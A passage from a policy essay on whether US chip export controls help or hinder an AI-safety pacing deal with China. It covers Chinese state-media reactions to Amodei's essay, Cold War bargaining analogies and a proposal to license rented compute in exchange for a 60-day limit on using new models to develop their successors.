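Chinese critics think the controls discredit the talk of safety. The phrase "Cold War playbook", which English-language reports quoted in September, comes from a Global Times commentary, though Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, attributes it to Xi. Beijing Daily reposted the commentary on 13 September under a headline accusing America's "tech right" of producing a Cold War script.

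The Global Times commentary accepts that AI poses dangers for all humanity but objects to the order of Amodei's steps, which it describes as choking China's supply of technology to widen the gap and then offering talks on slowing down together. It calls trying to discuss global AI safety while containing China a wrong judgement and an unattainable delusion. The commentary is hostile, but it describes Amodei's position more or less correctly.

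Stan reports that the Commerce Ministry called the essay further proof that the United States sought "technological hegemony in AI", treating one executive's opinion as government policy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, shared the suspicion, writing in a widely read post that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI cheap and open to everyone (translated by Zhang, 2026, in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). China would need people like him to keep to a speed limit and report colleagues who broke it.

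Xi nevertheless agreed to the AI incident channel twelve days after Amodei's essay appeared, and called for joint work on AI risks on the day the November rule took effect. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China Daily, another state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to blunt China's advance but supported an official dialogue on AI safety. Controls have evidently not stopped Beijing from accepting measures that require few concessions from it. They are a much bigger obstacle to limiting the pace of AI development, an idea China already has reason to distrust. Falcucci describes Amodei's emphasis on controls as giving up political room for manoeuvre to gain material leverage, and that leverage is useful only if Washington uses it.

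### Trading controls for a limit

Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein want Washington to "trade throttling for pacing", in the words of their subtitle. Washington would threaten to hold back Chinese AI development, and drop the threat if China joined a mutual deal. Salib and Goldstein published the proposal six weeks before the November rule, the kind of measure that could make such a threat believable.

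This position fits the Cold War record best, since it gives the rival something in return, as Nixon did with Safeguard. But it depends on conditions that the cases above often failed to meet. The rival must want what is offered, and Carter's grain embargo failed because the Soviets could buy grain from Argentina. China cannot buy equally good chips elsewhere today, but it is trying to make its own, so the offer will probably lose value each year. American allies would also have to cooperate, because the machines that make the best chips come from the Netherlands. And Washington must be willing to relax the controls, which neither Chhabra nor Amodei wants.

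The Trump administration has not connected its controls to AI safety. The BIS announcement presents the November rule as closing a gap and gives no condition for lifting it. Bessent said in an interview after the summit that the United States would keep restricting advanced chips, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump told Fox News that he might let China buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they were no longer the best, and CNA mentions nothing that he wanted in exchange. Selling the chips without getting anything in exchange would repeat the mistake of the grain sales.

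Rented computing power would be easier to trade for a safety agreement than chips. Suppose Washington let Chinese companies rent 100,000 advanced chips in Malaysia for as long as China enforced a 60-day wait before using new models to develop their successors. If China broke the agreement, the data centres could cut off its companies within a day. The companies would keep the models they had already trained, whereas they could also train more if Washington had sold them the chips. Amodei told Schneider in 2025 that he worried less about rented chips because the owner can withdraw access instantly, though he still wanted large-scale renting stopped.

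The offer has two weaknesses. A Chinese company could do the forbidden research at home, where no foreign operator would see it, so Washington would still need a way to detect a breach. Beijing might also put a low value on the computing power because Washington could switch it off at will, which is why Washington would like to offer it.

China's handling of minerals is a better model than Jackson–Vanik for a control meant for bargaining. It suspended its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony for two months, until 27 January 2027, without repealing it. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund says in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that this date roughly matches the end of the tariff truce on 10 January. If the talks go badly, Beijing can let the suspension lapse without announcing anything new. Washington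 could likewise issue short licences for rented chips and renew them while China kept its side of an AI agreement. But unless it kept the licences separate from the tariff talks, a quarrel over steel or soybeans could end the AI agreement as well.
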